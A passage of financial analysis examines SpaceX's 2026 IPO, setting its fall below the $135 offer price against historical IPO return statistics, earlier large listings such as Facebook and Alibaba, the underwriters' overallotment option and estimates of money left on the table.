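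All 30 technology companies in Truist's sample fell far below an earlier high during their first year, and the median worst fall was 54%. SpaceX's drop from $225.64 in June to $104.83 in August was also 54%, or 46% using closing prices. The size of the drop was ordinary, though it happened quickly, in seven weeks. If a stock's price moved randomly with SpaceX's November volatility of 83% a year, a fall of more than half from an earlier high within twelve months would be normal.

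Schaeffer's Investment Research's *What History Says About Buying Broken IPOs* (2026) found that earlier stocks that had fallen below their IPO price gained an average of more than 7% over the next month. Only about half went up, with the winners rising 28% and the losers falling 15%. After six months, the median stock had lost 13%, and fewer than a third had gained.

SpaceX has roughly followed the first part of that pattern. A month after the shares first closed below $135, they were about 10% above that close. By 4 December, with six weeks of the half-year left, they were less than 1% above it.

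### Three years later

Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings: Updated Long-run Statistics* (2025) tracks longer-term returns for 9,181 US IPOs from 1980 to 2023, using prices up to the end of 2024. Someone who bought each stock at its first closing price and held it for three years, or until it left the exchange, earned 19.4% on average. The US stock market returned 39.6% over the same periods, a gap of 20.2 percentage points, equivalent to 5.4% a year.

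Investors who paid the offer price did much better, earning 36.5%, about three points less than the market. (Ritter's table lists the gap as –.03%, which must be an error for about –3%.) The poor reputation of IPOs as investments therefore comes mostly from the returns of investors who bought after the first day.

Many IPOs lose money even when the average return is positive. In an older version of the sample, with 8,883 IPOs from 1975 to 2020, 34% were down more than half from their offer price after three years. The average return from the offer price was still +41%, because a few companies had very large gains. Yahoo's shares rose 154% on their first day in 1996 and another 3,590% over the next three years.

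Larger companies have done better. Among companies with at least $100 million in annual sales, 43% were at or below the offer price after three years, compared with 55% of all IPOs. Ritter said in Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* that sales distinguished the stronger performers from the weaker ones.

Lack of profit matters less than it first appears. The next table shows average three-year returns, measured from the first day's closing price, for several groups of IPOs that could include SpaceX's. The last row comes from Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs*, which uses a newer edition of Ritter's data.

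| Group | Number of IPOs | Three-year return | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1980–2023 | 9,181 | +19.4% | –20.2 points |
| Sales of $1 billion or more | 835 | +32.2% | –1.8 points |
| Unprofitable | 3,874 | –0.6% | –30.5 points |
| Unprofitable, sales above $100 million | 1,011 | +26.6% | –2.3 points |
| The same, technology only, without 1999–2000 | 417 | +41.2% | +11.1 points |
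| Price above 40 times sales, sales of at least $100 million | | –44.8% | –58.5 points |

Unprofitable IPOs did badly mainly because so many of the companies were very small. Among companies with sales above $100 million, the unprofitable ones trailed the market by 2.3 percentage points and the profitable ones by 3.0. In a stricter comparison with older companies of similar size and valuation, the profitable ones did better by 5.6 points and the unprofitable ones did worse by 5.8.

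The last row is the worrying one for SpaceX, which went public at 95 times its 2025 revenue. A 44.8% loss from its first close would take the shares to about $89 by June 2029. But bad timing seems to have contributed to the losses in that row. The market returned only about 14% over those companies' holding periods, compared with 39.6% over the full sample's, so many of the expensive companies must have listed shortly before a weak market, as companies did in 1999 and 2000.

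The expensive IPOs also gained an average of 93.6% on their first day, while SpaceX gained 19%. As a rough guide, multiplying the two averages for the expensive IPOs suggests that investors who paid the offer price about broke even over three years. Investors who paid SpaceX's offer price had a much smaller first-day gain to offset later losses.

SpaceX fits both the group that beat the market by 11 points and the group that trailed it by 58. The data don't show which similarity matters more, so base rates don't give a single forecast.

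### Facebook, Alibaba and other giants

Some well-known large IPOs fell below their offer prices much sooner than others. Uber listed at $45 in 2019 and closed at $41.57 on its first day. Facebook closed below its $38 offer price on its second day. Rivian, an electric truck maker, closed 29% above its $78 offer price on its first day in November 2021, but a year later its shares traded at less than half the offer price.

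Alibaba's shares rose even more on their first day, gaining 38% from $68 to $93.89, but they were at about $65 a year later, according to Moneyfarm's *The biggest IPOs in history, and what happened next*. By January 2020 they had reached $230.

Facebook had the longest slide of the cases that later turned out well. Its lowest close was $17.73 in September 2012, 53% below its $38 offer price, and the shares didn't close above the offer price again until August 2013. SpaceX's first spell below $135 lasted 17 sessions.

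The next table uses The Motley Fool's returns for four earlier giants, all measured from the offer price.

| Company | Offer price | After three months | Latest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, 2008 | $11 | +92% | +2,854% |
| Facebook, 2012 | $38 | –47% | +1,572% |
| SoftBank Corp, 2018 | 150 yen | about –10% | +43% |
| Saudi Aramco, 2019 | 32 riyals | –23%, but probably –7% | –13%, but probably +5% |
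| SpaceX, 2026 | $135 | roughly +10% | –2% |

(The latest returns are to May 2026, except for SpaceX's, which is to 4 December. The prices for Visa and SoftBank allow for later share splits. Aramco gave shareholders one free share for every ten they held in 2022 and again in 2023, and price databases lower the older prices to match. The Motley Fool seems to have compared those lowered prices with the original 32 riyals. The second figure in each Aramco cell corrects for this.)

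Of The Motley Fool's ten, Visa had the best first three months and Facebook had the worst, but they have been the two best long-term investments. Neither company's early share price was a useful guide to its next decade.

Ten cases are also too few for a reliable probability. If five of ten giant IPOs were below their offer price after a year, the true chance could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is Already Pulling Back From Its High* (2026) cites 22V Research's median one-year return of –31.9% for companies worth more than $50 billion at their IPO, but that figure is based on only seven companies.

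The measured return on an IPO can vary widely with the starting price. 24/7 Wall St. lists Alibaba's one-year return as –27%, while the $65 price that Moneyfarm reports is only 4% below the offer price. The larger loss makes sense only for someone who bought at around the first day's close. Many comparisons of SpaceX with earlier IPOs mix returns from the offer price with returns from the first day's close without distinguishing them.

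Chance events after a listing also matter. Aramco's first three months ended on 11 March 2020, during an oil price war and at the start of a pandemic. None of the earlier large IPOs combined SpaceX's size, losses and very small float. Advisor Perspectives (2026) warned before the listing that comparisons with past technology IPOs "may not apply" to companies this important to the whole market.

### How underwriters hold up a price

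Underwriters can support a new stock by buying back the extra shares they have sold. SpaceX's banks sold 83,333,333 of these, for $11.25 billion.

Whether it was cheaper to buy that many on the exchange or to take new ones from SpaceX at $135 depended on the share price:

| Share price | Cheaper source | Cost of the extra shares | Banks' gain | Extra money for SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160.95 | SpaceX | $11.25 billion | none | $11.25 billion |
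| $130.00 | The exchange | $10.83 billion | $0.42 billion | none |

(The table ignores fees and assumes that the banks could buy all the shares at one price.)

At SpaceX's first closing price, the banks would have paid $13.41 billion to buy the shares on the exchange and lost $2.16 billion, so they bought new shares from the company instead.

That left them with no shares to buy back in July. They could still have bought shares with their own money, but they would have been betting on the stock instead of profiting from buying back shares they owed.

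The underwriters' 30-day option would have expired on about 11 July anyway, four days before the first trade below $135, judging by the date of SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

Even if the option had still been open, it would probably have supported the price only briefly. The extra 83 million shares were about as many as investors traded on an ordinary day in early July. Buying them all might have kept the price near $135 for a day or two, but it could hardly have offset several weeks of selling.

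Underwriters supported Facebook's share price on its first day of trading, 18 May 2012. The shares opened at about $42, fell to the $38 offer price, where the underwriters were buying, and closed at $38.23. But the underwriters had oversold only about 63 million shares, while investors traded more than 500 million that day. On the next trading day the shares closed at $34.03, 10% below the offer price.

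Facebook's first-day gain of 0.6% was partly due to support from the banks, so the second day's closing price was a better measure of what investors would pay. SpaceX's first-day gain of 19% did not depend on such support.

Ritter's data also show signs of this practice. In his data, 13% of new stocks finished the first day at exactly the offer price, and very few would have if nobody supported them. The share fell from 22% in the 1980s to 5.5% since 2001. US exchanges used to quote prices in fractions such as eighths of a dollar, which made an exact match much more likely, so the decline in the share doesn't necessarily mean that banks now provide less support.

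### Was $135 a fair price?

SpaceX's offer price looks too low given the first-day rise, but too high given the July fall. Ritter measures underpricing as "money left on the table". He takes the gain per share between the offer price and the first close, then multiplies it by how many shares the base offer contained. For SpaceX this comes to $14.4 billion, more than the $13.1 billion total for all 90 US IPOs that Ritter counted in 2025.

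Applying the same calculation to later closing prices gives very different answers:

| Close | Share price | Gain or loss for buyers in the base offer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | $160.95 | +$14.4 billion |
| 16 June | $201.80 | +$37.1 billion |
| 16 July | $131.11 | –$2.2 billion |
| 5 August | $108.27 | –$14.9 billion |
| 12 October | $163.41 | +$15.8 billion |
| 4 December | $132.01 | –$1.7 billion |

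SpaceX underpriced its IPO by about $14 billion relative to the first closing price, and overpriced it by almost the same amount relative to the August low.

The first close is a useful comparison because it came only a day after the offer price was set, with hardly any news about the business in between. But many of the buyers that day had missed out on the IPO and were competing for a small float. The July prices came after much of that excitement had passed, but they also reflect a month of events that SpaceX's bankers could not have known about in June, including the slump in technology shares and the aborted Starship launch.

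SpaceX's first-day gain of 19% was about normal and does not by itself show that the IPO was badly priced. Companies normally sell IPO shares at a discount because investors want some reward for buying a stock that has never traded. Since 2020, US companies that priced their IPOs within the range they first announced have gained 21% on average on the first day. SpaceX never published a range, but it is comparable because it also kept the price it first announced. Renaissance Capital called it a "Goldilocks" debut, because a much smaller rise would have looked like a failure and a much larger one like pure hype.

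The later fall is also weak evidence against the offer price. The shares lost 18.5% from the first close to 16 July, but a stock with 83% annual volatility typically moves by about 24% in a month, so a drop of that size could easily follow a reasonable offer price. The December price was within 3% of $135, but this is little evidence that the bankers priced the shares well. A typical move over six months would be almost 60%, so the close match is mostly luck.

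The large investors who had wanted to pay no more than about $115 a share could eventually have bought at that price. The shares closed below $115 on seven days, all between 27 July and 6 August.
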